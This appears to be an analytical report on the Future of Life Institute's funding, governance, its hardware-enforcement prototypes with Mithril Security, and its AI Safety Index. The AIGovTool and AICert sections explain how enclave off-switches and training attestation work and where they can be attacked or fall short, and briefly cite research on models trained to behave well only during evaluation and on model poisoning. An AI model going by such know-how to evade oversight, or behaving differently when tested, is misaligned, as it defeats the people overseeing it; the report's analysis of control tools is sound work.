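Jaan Tallinn has been on FLI's board since its founding and has donated to it. He is also one of Anthropic's earliest investors. Dario Amodei approached him for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn then led a $124 million funding round that year, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (2026).

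Faisal puts the stake's reported value at about $18 billion. That would be roughly 1% of Anthropic, since InternetUA valued another investor's 0.5% at about $8.75 billion at the end of the first day's trading. *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) reports an Estonian business newspaper's estimate that Tallinn's entire fortune was €15.5 billion on the day trading began, up from €10.3 billion a few months earlier. These are outside estimates, but they suggest that most of Tallinn's wealth now depends on a company that FLI wants governments to restrain. The $81 billion share sale (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*) also gave the stake a public price that changes every trading day.

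FLI does not mention Tallinn's stake in Anthropic on its finances page. It names Anthropic as a company whose money it refuses, and a few lines later introduces Tallinn only as a director and past donor. FLI used to acknowledge more plainly that one donor had a say, writing that donors had no influence on its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". It now describes him as one vote among five on the board and says that its conflict-of-interest rules bind all five directors equally.

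Under the Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), a director has a potential conflict when a financial interest might influence their judgement, or might appear to. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic easily meets that test for any decision that affects the company. The policy exempts remote interests, such as a mutual fund that holds a little of a company's stock, but that exemption doesn't cover a direct holding worth billions.

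A director with a potential conflict of interest must tell the board all relevant facts. The director then leaves the meeting while the others discuss and vote on whether a conflict exists. If they find one, the director may give them information but must leave again before the final discussion and vote on the transaction.

The policy's weak point is the word "transaction", because FLI wrote the procedure mainly for deals that might enrich a director, such as a contract with the director's own firm. Campaigning for a ban on superintelligence or publishing a grade for Anthropic's safety practices involves no deal with Anthropic. The policy does say that everyone must put FLI's interests first in all decisions, including those outside the detailed procedure. But it is unclear whether Tallinn has to leave the room when the board discusses a position that could move Anthropic's share price. The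 secretary must record any conflicts in the minutes, but the policy doesn't require FLI to publish them.

Like Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna is a co-founder and director with ties to a frontier AI company. She has worked as a research scientist at Google's DeepMind. FLI would refuse a donation from Google, but its donation rule does not prevent people from a Google laboratory from serving on its board.

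There is good evidence that Tallinn's stake in Anthropic has not softened his views. *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) notes that in 2011, long before Anthropic existed, he put the chance of human extinction from an AI catastrophe in double figures. In early December 2026, when the shares were newly listed, he told the BBC that using AI to help build more AI was a process that "needs to stop". *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he wants a moratorium on training.

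A moratorium would probably hurt Anthropic's share price, since investors are paying for growth. Tallinn did say that current models could stay in use, so Anthropic could keep selling them while nobody overtook it. Still, his position seems hard to explain as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, which is how some critics dismiss calls for regulation from inside the industry. A company valued at well over $1 trillion has more to lose from a halt than from competition, and FLI's own demand for a ban on superintelligence is further evidence against that explanation.

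All of this evidence concerns FLI's broad positions. A conflict of interest could more easily affect small choices that outsiders rarely see being made, such as which company FLI criticises first or how harshly it words a report. FLI could easily reduce the doubt by disclosing the stake on its finances page and stating when Tallinn withdraws from decisions.

### Buterin's objection

In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI. He wrote that he had supported it because of a roadmap that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as work on peace and on helping people find out what is true. FLI had since turned to cultural and political action. By his account, FLI justified the change by arguing that the situation had changed since 2021 because artificial general intelligence was approaching, and that it had to counter the AI companies' lobbying money.

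Buterin objects partly to the method, because he fears that large, well-funded political campaigns can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile". Governments might ban open-source AI, for example, or back one approved company to develop the technology. He also thinks rules requiring AI models to refuse dangerous requests are easy to get around. He would rather fund defensive technology, and recently committed about $40 million for secure hardware and systems.

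FLI can reply that it never hid its interest in policy. In its tax filing for 2021, the year of the gift, it listed policy advocacy among its activities, and it gave $120,000 to another group for advocacy on the EU's AI Act. But Buterin is right about the scale. FLI spent $210,000 on advertising and promotion in 2021 and $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025. The categories may not match exactly, but differences in bookkeeping wouldn't explain a gap that large.

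The dispute is strong evidence that FLI is independent of its largest donor. Buterin gave it far more than all its other donors combined, publicly objected to its work, and could not stop it. By September FLI was hosting senators in Washington. Most advocacy groups could not risk offending a donor of that size.

It also shows how few people can hold FLI to account. Buterin attached no conditions, so he has no obvious legal complaint, and other donors give too little to put much pressure on FLI by leaving. The remaining checks are charity law, public criticism and the five directors, including Tallinn, the only donor who still has a vote. Giving Buterin a veto might not have helped, since a man who became rich from cryptocurrency has no better claim to speak for the public than FLI does. But the endowment that protects FLI from pressure by AI companies also protects it from pressure by people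 who share its aims and think it is making a mistake.

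## Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute: building tools to enforce AI rules

FLI refuses donations from AI companies but can still work with suppliers, and in 2023 it started building software with Mithril Security, a Paris start-up that made tools for running AI models on protected hardware. Daniel Huynh, who had worked on privacy technology at Microsoft, founded the company with two colleagues in April 2021. It was tiny, and Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round backed by Auriga Partners* (2023) records an investment of about what FLI spent each month that year.

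Regulators mostly have to take AI developers at their word, a weakness that FLI and Mithril wanted to fix. For example, a law can require a company to release only the version of a model that passed a safety test, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company did so. The two organisations published two prototypes, AIGovTool (November 2023), which controls how a customer uses a finished model, and AICert (July 2024), which records how a developer trained a model.

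### AIGovTool: leasing a model without handing it over

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without limit or retrain it to remove its safeguards, so companies usually keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in queries. Some customers would rather run the model on their own machines, for instance to keep their data private, but they could then easily copy the weights without the owner knowing. AIGovTool is meant for owners who want to lease models to such customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) suggests that the United States could one day lease advanced models to its allies in the same way.

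AIGovTool depends on a secure enclave, an area of a computer's memory that the processor isolates and encrypts. Even an administrator with full control of the machine should not be able to read its contents. The tool used SGX, Intel's version of this technology.

Remote attestation lets the owner of the model check that the borrower isn't faking the enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program inside the enclave and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. The owner can then check remotely that the signature came from a genuine Intel chip and that the fingerprint matches the expected program. If the borrower has changed the program, for example by deleting the part that limits queries, the fingerprint will be different and the owner can refuse to send the model.

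Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out the whole process, which goes roughly like this:

1. The owner supplies the borrower with a server that has the enclave software on it but no model.
2. The owner starts a server of its own and sets a budget, meaning the number of queries the borrower may make.
3. The enclave connects to the owner's server and sends its attestation report.
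4. If the report is in order, the two machines agree on an encryption key. The owner sends the encrypted model, and only the enclave can decrypt it.
5. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the owner's server that some of the budget is left.
6. When the budget runs out, the enclave requests more, and the owner approves or refuses.
7. The owner can shut down its server at any time, and the enclave then refuses every further query.

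Suppose a company leases a hospital a model that reads chest X-rays, with a budget of 100 queries. Once the hospital has used all 100, the next query fails, and the company approves another 50. After 20 of those, the company learns that somebody has stolen a doctor's password, so it switches off its server. The next query fails, although the hospital has 30 left. Disconnecting the enclave that runs the model from the internet would not help the thief, because the enclave cannot answer without approval from the company's server.

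The public demonstration, which was close to this example, ran COVIDNet, a small model that checks X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Counting queries works well for a model like that because every image takes about the same computing. It would work less well for a language model, where one request can take thousands of times as much computing as another. The budget also doesn't restrict what the user asks for, so a borrower with 100 queries can make 100 harmful ones.

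Mithril describes the enclave as a kind of "AI DRM". Film and music companies use DRM, or digital rights management, to stop customers from copying their products. The comparison is a good one because the model's owner has all the control in AIGovTool, and no regulator takes part. The tool could help a responsible company control a careless customer, but it does not stop a company from breaking the rules with its own model. A government or an international body would need at least shared control of the off-switch to enforce public rules.

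FLI acknowledged that the prototype was not necessarily ready for use. Intel's ordinary processors were too slow, and some known attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. The speed problem rules out large language models, which FLI worries about most, because they run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. In *Mithril Security Summer Update*, Raphaël Millet, one of Mithril's founders, calls it "quite unrealistic" to run such models on BlindAI, the older Mithril software that AIGovTool was built from. The attacks matter because the borrower has the machine in its own building and can spend as long as it likes attacking it, whereas a cloud customer can't physically reach an enclave in the cloud company's data centre.

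FLI also told readers, correctly, that the security firm Quarkslab had audited BlindAI. Millet says the auditors found no vulnerabilities. But Mithril had engaged the auditors itself, according to Quarkslab's *Security audit of Mithril Security BlindAI*, and they examined BlindAI, not the query budget and off-switch that AIGovTool added. Mithril said in its own article that it no longer maintained BlindAI. FLI left that out of its article, though it was more open than Mithril about the hardware attacks.

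### AICert: proving how a developer trained a model

Nobody can look at a model's weights and see which data produced them. Publishing the code and data doesn't prove that they produced the model, because training twice on the same material usually gives different weights, and repeating a large training run would be very expensive. A developer could therefore secretly train a model on the questions in a safety test, or train it to hide a behaviour until after the test. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to behave well during evaluation and badly later. Mithril had shown with its own PoisonGPT demonstration how easily someone could tamper with a model so that it spread misinformation.

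AICert uses hashes to tie the weights to the material that went into them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a different file that matches a given hash. An outsider can therefore check that two large files are identical by comparing their hashes.

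The hashes need to be kept somewhere that the developer can't quietly edit. AICert puts them in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already have. A TPM contains registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. When it receives a new measurement *m*, it replaces the old value *R* with

*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two strings are joined together. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so a developer cannot remove one afterwards without starting again.

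As the computer starts up, it hashes its basic software into the registers, which would reveal any tampering with the machine. AICert then records the training code and the data. When training ends, it adds the hash of the finished weights, and the TPM signs the result. The signed record is called an "AI bill of materials", after manufacturers' parts lists. Someone who later receives the model can check the signature and hash the weights to confirm that it is the model in the record. If they also have the data, they can hash that too and check whether it is the data the developer claims to have used.

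AICert can prove which data was used to train a model, but someone still has to read the data to know what it contains. For example, a developer might claim to have trained a medical chatbot on a file of 10,000 questions and answers, but have secretly added another 50 that promote a particular drug. If an inspector hashes the 10,000-question file, the result will differ from the hash in the record, exposing the fraud. But if the developer hands over all 10,050 and calls them ordinary medical questions, the hashes will match.

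Aguirre and Millet overstate what AICert can verify. They write that a verifier can attest that training introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger). Near the end of the same article, however, they say the project has not yet addressed how to detect poisoned data and models. Millet later wrote, more accurately, that AICert logs the training process but does not audit it.

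The other limits they list are serious. AICert covered only fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, so it couldn't show how much computing went into the original model, which is the figure the EU AI Act's computing threshold depends on. It worked only with data publicly available online, whereas frontier companies keep most of their training data secret. No outside party had audited it. It also ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and used a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider supplies as software. Anyone relying on this version therefore had to trust Microsoft, although Aguirre and Millet present the method as needing no trusted third party.

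### What FLI and Mithril got out of it

FLI favours rules on the computing power that companies use for AI. Opponents object that nobody could enforce such rules, or that enforcement would need intrusive surveillance. FLI wanted evidence against both objections and presented its work with Mithril as an answer to them. The work answers the surveillance objection quite well, since an enclave can count a customer's queries without showing them to anyone. It is a much weaker answer to the enforcement objection, because enforcing a budget on a small medical model on a rented machine tells us little about whether the same method would hold against a government that wanted to break it. FLI also hoped, more modestly, that such demonstrations would persuade chipmakers and policymakers to put better security features into future hardware, and a prototype may be enough for that.

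Mithril Security gained publicity. In its article about AIGovTool, it pointed readers to two of its other products, BlindChat and BlindLlama, and invited them to get in touch about partnerships. It also listed AIGovTool and AICert on its website as its own products.

Mithril also had a commercial interest in the rules. In *Our Journey To Democratize Confidential AI*, Huynh describes an earlier AICert that Mithril decided not to launch because there was too little demand, which he attributed to low awareness of the risks and fragmented regulation. The post appears to date from late 2023, several months before FLI and Mithril released AICert together. Millet says that Mithril designed AICert in partnership with FLI, which may be true of the later version, but the basic idea was already Mithril's. FLI thus helped revive a shelved product while campaigning for stricter rules that would likely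 increase demand for it.

This is a mild case of the problem that worries critics of such partnerships. FLI had wanted tougher regulation for years before it worked with Mithril, and Mithril had little power to shape a law. Both tools were also released under an open-source licence that lets anyone, including Mithril's competitors, use, change or sell the code. Even so, an advocacy group that recommends a technical solution should tell its readers when its partner sells that solution. FLI did describe Mithril as a start-up specialising in this hardware, so an attentive reader could infer the commercial interest.

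### Who paid whom

Neither organisation has disclosed a payment for the work. The best evidence of one is Mithril's home page, *Bringing Transparency and Privacy in AI*, which quotes Anthony Aguirre, then FLI's executive director, under the heading "What our clients say" and links to a "customer story". This suggests that FLI paid Mithril, but Mithril used the heading loosely. Another of the "clients", the head of an unnamed healthcare start-up, says only that Mithril "appears to offer a solution", which doesn't sound like someone who has bought it.

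FLI's accounts don't show whether either organisation paid the other. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) names 16 organisations that received grants, with the amounts, but doesn't mention Mithril at all. A fee for services could be included in the $3.2 million that FLI spent on education and outreach or the $2.2 million it spent on policy. In their tax filings, US charities have to name only their five best-paid contractors, and only those who received more than $100,000, so a smaller fee might not appear there. Most likely, FLI paid Mithril a modest amount or each side covered its own costs. It is much less likely that Mithril paid FLI, given how little money Mithril had.

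Mithril received a grant from OpenAI, a frontier AI company, for software that would run AI models on GPUs without letting even the provider's administrators see a customer's data. Huynh announced the grant in *Mithril Security is supported by OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant to build Confidential AI* but did not give the amount. It was probably small, because SC Media reported that the whole programme was worth $1 million and that OpenAI would make awards in steps of $10,000, as cash or as credits for using its models. OpenAI had received more than 600 applications by June 2024, when its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) highlighted Mithril's project and seven others.

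OpenAI had its own reasons to want this software. It would ease customers' fears about sending confidential data to an AI company, and OpenAI had listed confidential computing on GPUs among its ideas for applicants. The grant was for a different product from the ones Mithril made with FLI, although that product and AICert both depended on TPMs. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced either joint project.

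OpenAI, which FLI had asked to stop training its most powerful models, was therefore helping to fund FLI's technical partner. That doesn't break FLI's rule, and it hardly threatens FLI's independence, since FLI received nothing and could have found another supplier. But the disclosure was uneven, because Mithril advertised the grant on its home page, while the article that Aguirre and Millet published a month after OpenAI's announcement describes Mithril to FLI's readers without mentioning the grant.

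### The sale of Mithril and the next generation of hardware

Mithril was already moving into another business when AICert came out. In early 2024 Huynh announced that the company would put its resources into LaVague, a set of tools for building AI agents that operate websites. Sifted's *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup* (2025) reported that H Company, a French developer of AI agents that had raised $220 million, bought Mithril in the second half of 2024. Huynh joined H Company and later left. H Company's chief executive, Charles Kantor, said in Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) that he had wanted Mithril for its security work and its staff, and that H Company's products did not use Mithril's web automation technology.

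Millet had promised a better AIGovTool for 2025 that would run on GPUs, let several parties own a model together, and include a switch to slow a model down without stopping it. There is no sign that any of this was released. Mithril's related projects also seem to be inactive. BlindChat's code had not changed since October 2024 when Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, checked it in April 2025. Because AIGovTool has an open licence, FLI did not lose the work when Mithril was sold, and anyone can take up the code, but continuing it would require engineers.

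FLI remained interested in the idea but changed how it funded it. In late 2024 it joined a funding round for research on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which would build rule enforcement into AI chips. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), FLI contributed $1 million of the $4.1 million total and FLI director Jaan Tallinn contributed $2.7 million. All of FLI's listed money was for universities, the research institute Mila and the Center for AI Safety, while almost all of Tallinn's was for three companies. The fund published each recipient and amount, so outsiders know far more about these grants than about FLI's arrangement with Mithril.

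In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) explain how these chips might work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip. The second processor could limit the size of a training run, or block large computations by anyone without a valid licence. Changing the rules would require signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as five out of seven governments.

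This design would deal with two weaknesses of AIGovTool. No single company would control the rules, and the hardware would be much harder for its holder to attack. It could also work without a connection to anyone else's server. But Petrie and colleagues expected the research to take several years and were unsure how secure the result would be. They were also seriously concerned that governments would use compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules. One remedy they suggested was to let owners return permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a cap on how many chips can work together.

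After Trump's "kill switch" remark in April 2026, Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, replied that advanced systems need "a robust off-switch" so that people never lose control of them. AIGovTool had demonstrated a simple off-switch, but it works only because the borrower has no copy of the model outside the enclave. AI developers have copies of their own models, so they could keep running them after a government used the switch, unless the chips blocked it.

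## The AI Safety Index: companies answer questions from a group that grades them

Mithril and FLI wanted the same tools to exist, but for the AI Safety Index, FLI needs help from companies whose plans it wants governments to stop. The index gives the leading AI companies letter grades for how well they manage the risks of their models. FLI has published four editions since December 2024. Before each edition, it sends every company a questionnaire, so a company that answers provides evidence to people who may well grade it a D.

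The Future of Life Institute (FLI) refuses donations from AI companies, so the companies it grades don't pay for the index. The reviewers are volunteers, according to the two-page summary of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026). FLI writes there that competition may reward profits over safety, and that it wants to create "reputational pressure" toward safety.

### How FLI made the Summer 2026 edition

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. According to the report, FLI chose them mainly by their models' April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably explains why Mistral appears for the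 first time.

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The evidence came from company documents, research papers, news reports, safety benchmarks and the survey. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, shared its evidence, and FLI used benchmarks that the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, had put together.

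FLI then sent everything to seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer used written standards to give every company a letter grade in the domains closest to their expertise. For safety frameworks, a B requires defined thresholds and oversight with only minor gaps, and an F means the company has no credible framework. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

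Reviewers weigh the evidence at their own discretion, so one can treat a company's military contracts as decisive while another ignores them. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or which facts mattered most to them. If the reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, averaging the domain grades would make each of the four indicators on existential safety count two and a half times as much as each of the ten on information sharing.

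Companies control most of the evidence, and FLI acknowledges that this seriously limits the index. Reviewers often cannot tell whether a company lacks a safeguard or simply has not described it. For example, FLI does not grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose that information.

Chinese companies are particularly hard to grade because they tend to follow government standards and draft rules, while American companies publish voluntary pledges. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave failing grades to DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, since renamed Z.ai, but acknowledged that it was scoring them on norms less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Reviewers now get a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain.

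### What the survey asks

FLI emailed the survey to the companies on 20 April. It has 34 questions, although FLI gives the number as 35 in its description of its method. Sixteen are about whistleblowing, including who can report a concern, to whom, and what protection they get. Six cover testing by outsiders before a model's release, three cover the use of new models inside the company, and nine cover safety frameworks, research teams and emergency plans. Most are multiple choice. Companies may skip any question, and FLI publishes the answers in full.

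Some companies gave unflattering answers. OpenAI said many of its own teams were already using the model before outside testers finished their safety tests. It also said no written policy required it to tell any outside authority if a model exceeded the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. FLI recommended that OpenAI change both practices. Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. It also said it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing so fast.

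Google DeepMind disclosed that it pays its outside testers and said the payments do not depend on their conclusions. FLI asked about such ties for the first time in this edition. The disclosure is useful even if the payments are fair, because a company that hires its own examiners could choose lenient ones.

FLI cannot check most of what companies tell it and has to assume they are truthful. It also made at least one mistake in publishing their survey answers. For the question about whether a company released the same version of its model that it had tested, the published table lists an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under both Google and OpenAI, so readers can't find out what OpenAI replied.

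### Participation since 2024

The first edition graded six companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (Hardin, 2024, *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*). The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) already had an appendix of company responses, but the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, remembers little interest at the start.

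Three of the seven companies in the July 2025 index answered its survey. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published responses from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, and recorded none from DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta or Anthropic, which usually ranks first in the index.

That December, the number of companies that answered rose to five out of eight. FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called this "a win for transparency". *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta was now the only American company that had not answered. The fifth response presumably came from Z.ai, which had also answered in July.

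In 2026, five of nine companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Five had also answered in December, but Meta had since joined and xAI had dropped out. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer either. Tegmark noted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that more than half of the companies had taken part, and said, "It shows that they care." The share had fallen, however, from 63% in December to 56%.

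A company may also answer for reasons other than caring. FLI grades companies whether or not they reply, and replying takes little more than staff time and lets a company fill gaps in the record with facts it chooses.

### How scores become letters

| Company | Answered survey | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | C+ |
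| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | F | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | F | D |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded |

FLI uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and a D- 0.7. It treats each value as the minimum for that letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of 2.7, so Anthropic gets a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of 2.3, so OpenAI gets a C. (One sentence in FLI's report gives OpenAI a C+, but the scorecard and the scale both make it a C.)

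Rounding to the nearest letter grade would have changed the headline results. Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI would have kept its C+. xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail. FLI noted that one company each from the United States, China and Europe had failed, and presented this as evidence that poor safety is a global problem. The scores support that conclusion, since all three companies are near the bottom, but the finding that one company failed in each region depends on the rounding rule.

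The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. This is more likely because companies with more to show are readier to answer than because answering earns a better grade, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not. xAI's fall from a D to an F is harder to interpret. Not answering may have lowered its grade, since reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and the survey asks about that. But they also cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to generate sexual images of children on a large scale.

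Existential safety is the weakest domain. The best grade on the scorecard is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine companies have an F. FLI writes that no company exceeds a C- in this domain, which is true but suggests that at least one company earned a C-.

The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Those companies scored above the rest because of their safety research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticized the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A company might discover that its model is deceiving people and still not know how to make it stop.

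### Credit for cooperating and agreeing with FLI

Two of the ten information-sharing indicators concern FLI itself: whether a company answered FLI's survey, and whether it endorsed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, FLI's 2025 call for a ban. Both indicators were already in the December 2025 edition, so FLI began grading companies on its statement within about two months of publishing it.

The survey indicator is fairly easy to defend because the answers are public and FLI gives similar credit for reporting to the G7's voluntary scheme on AI safety. The endorsement indicator is more troubling because a company could test its models thoroughly, protect whistleblowers and publish everything, and still believe that a ban on superintelligence would be bad policy. FLI argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint. That may be so, but the ban is also FLI's own political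 demand, and awarding marks for supporting it invites suspicion.

These two indicators can't have moved the results far. If a reviewer weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, the two would make up a fifth of that domain's score and a thirtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.14 points. That is still more than the 0.02 points by which OpenAI missed a C+ or the 0.04 by which Anthropic missed a B-.

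Z.ai's result suggests the real effect was smaller. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement in November 2025, a month after FLI published it. No leader of any other graded company signed, though FLI counted 15 current staff members of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Z.ai therefore did well on both indicators and Alibaba on neither, yet each got a D for information sharing. Companies with the same letter grade can differ by up to 0.3 points, but the reviewers evidently did not reward Z.ai much. FLI could remove the doubt by listing endorsements without having them graded.

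### Reviewers who are also advocates

FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Several campaign on the subject they are grading. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which lobbies for laws that bind these companies. David Krueger of the University of Montreal initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a UN conference around the time of publication that AI systems' behaviour in tests amounted to "big, flashing red warning lights". Axios reported that the panel includes advocates.

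Some reviewers also have institutional links to FLI. Krueger and Tegan Maharaj belong to Mila, which helps FLI steer the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Robert Trager directs the Oxford initiative that joined the coalition. The coalition launched after the reviewers had finished grading, but FLI had put money into hardware research at Mila in 2024.

None of this gives a reviewer a financial reason to favour or punish a particular company. The likelier problem is shared pessimism, since people who already believe that AI companies are reckless will probably give all of them low grades. That affects the grades much more than the ranking, so the finding that Anthropic has better safety practices than xAI is more reliable than the finding that it deserves a D+ on existential safety. A panel that included a few people who doubt that AI will cause extinction might have given Anthropic a B in that domain,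 or declined to grade it.

Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell also served on the first panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024). This overlap makes comparisons between editions more reliable than they would be with a new panel each time.

Anthropic's first place raises a separate doubt, because FLI director Jaan Tallinn owns a large stake in the company. FLI partly addresses this by having an outside panel set the grades instead of its board, though its staff choose the indicators and assemble the evidence. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and one blamed the company for undermining safety frameworks across the industry.

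### Mistral's objection

Mistral did not answer the survey, but after receiving an F it told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights, and the company says its business customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. It also argues that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models act as a check on it.

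The objection has some basis in the method. One indicator measures whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is very hard once the developer has published the weights. FLI gives no credit for publishing weights under any of its 37 indicators. FLI's supporters could reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. That risk is a reason to grade openness with care, because openness also has benefits.

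But openness does not explain most of Mistral's result. An open-weight company can publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy as easily as any other. Mistral agreed to publish a safety framework when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but it has not done so. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open-weight models, and both got a C- for current harms, the domain that includes the indicator on retraining. Mistral got an F in that domain, partly because its models did badly on safety benchmarks.

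### Whether companies have changed their policies

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". This is plausible, since somebody at each company has to gather the answers, and an embarrassing question may start an argument about why the answer is no. But Tegmark is not a neutral witness, and the Axios article quotes no company that confirms his claim. The companies' public reactions have been uninformative. After the December 2025 edition, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) received "Legacy media lies" from xAI, in what looked like an automated reply, and a general statement from Google DeepMind about continuing to innovate on safety.

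The best evidence that the index influences companies concerns their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full policy. A year later, Anthropic had published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, and Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some information about their whistleblowing policies. When Kulp asked about improvements, Tegmark cited Google's openness about its policy.

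FLI can take credit for what the companies disclosed in response to its survey, but it has a weaker claim to the whistleblowing policies themselves. OpenAI published its policy after journalists revealed that it contained clauses restricting criticism of the company. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and Anthropic still keeps its broader policy internal. A published policy does not guarantee good conduct. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

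Meta has improved more steadily than any other company. It got an F in 2024, according to the United Nations University, then a D in December 2025 and a D+ in 2026. In April 2026 it published a fuller safety framework that covers loss of control over AI for the first time. It also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, which is one of FLI's indicators. The timing fits other explanations at least as well as it fits FLI's account of its influence. FLI notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, and the reviewers observed that Meta's attitude to risk had changed after a leadership reshuffle.

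The clearest evidence against the index's influence is FLI's finding that four companies had weakened or dropped their commitments to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Commitment by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
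| OpenAI | Release only models that it rates as medium risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the "Critical" risk level until it has specified safeguards, but perhaps adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | None |
| Meta | Stop development at the "Critical" level and withhold release at the "High" level | Continue with mitigations at both levels |

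Google DeepMind dropped its commitment to put work on hold over three versions of its framework. In the first it wrote that it "would" do so, in the second that its response "may involve" doing so, and in the third it did not mention the subject.

Anthropic defends its change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on several developers, so a careful company that stops alone could make things worse. This argument has some merit, since the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused and a less careful company took the lead. But a promise to stop only when well ahead of everyone else will rarely apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The reviewers warned that if every company waits for its competitors, the result will be a race to the bottom.

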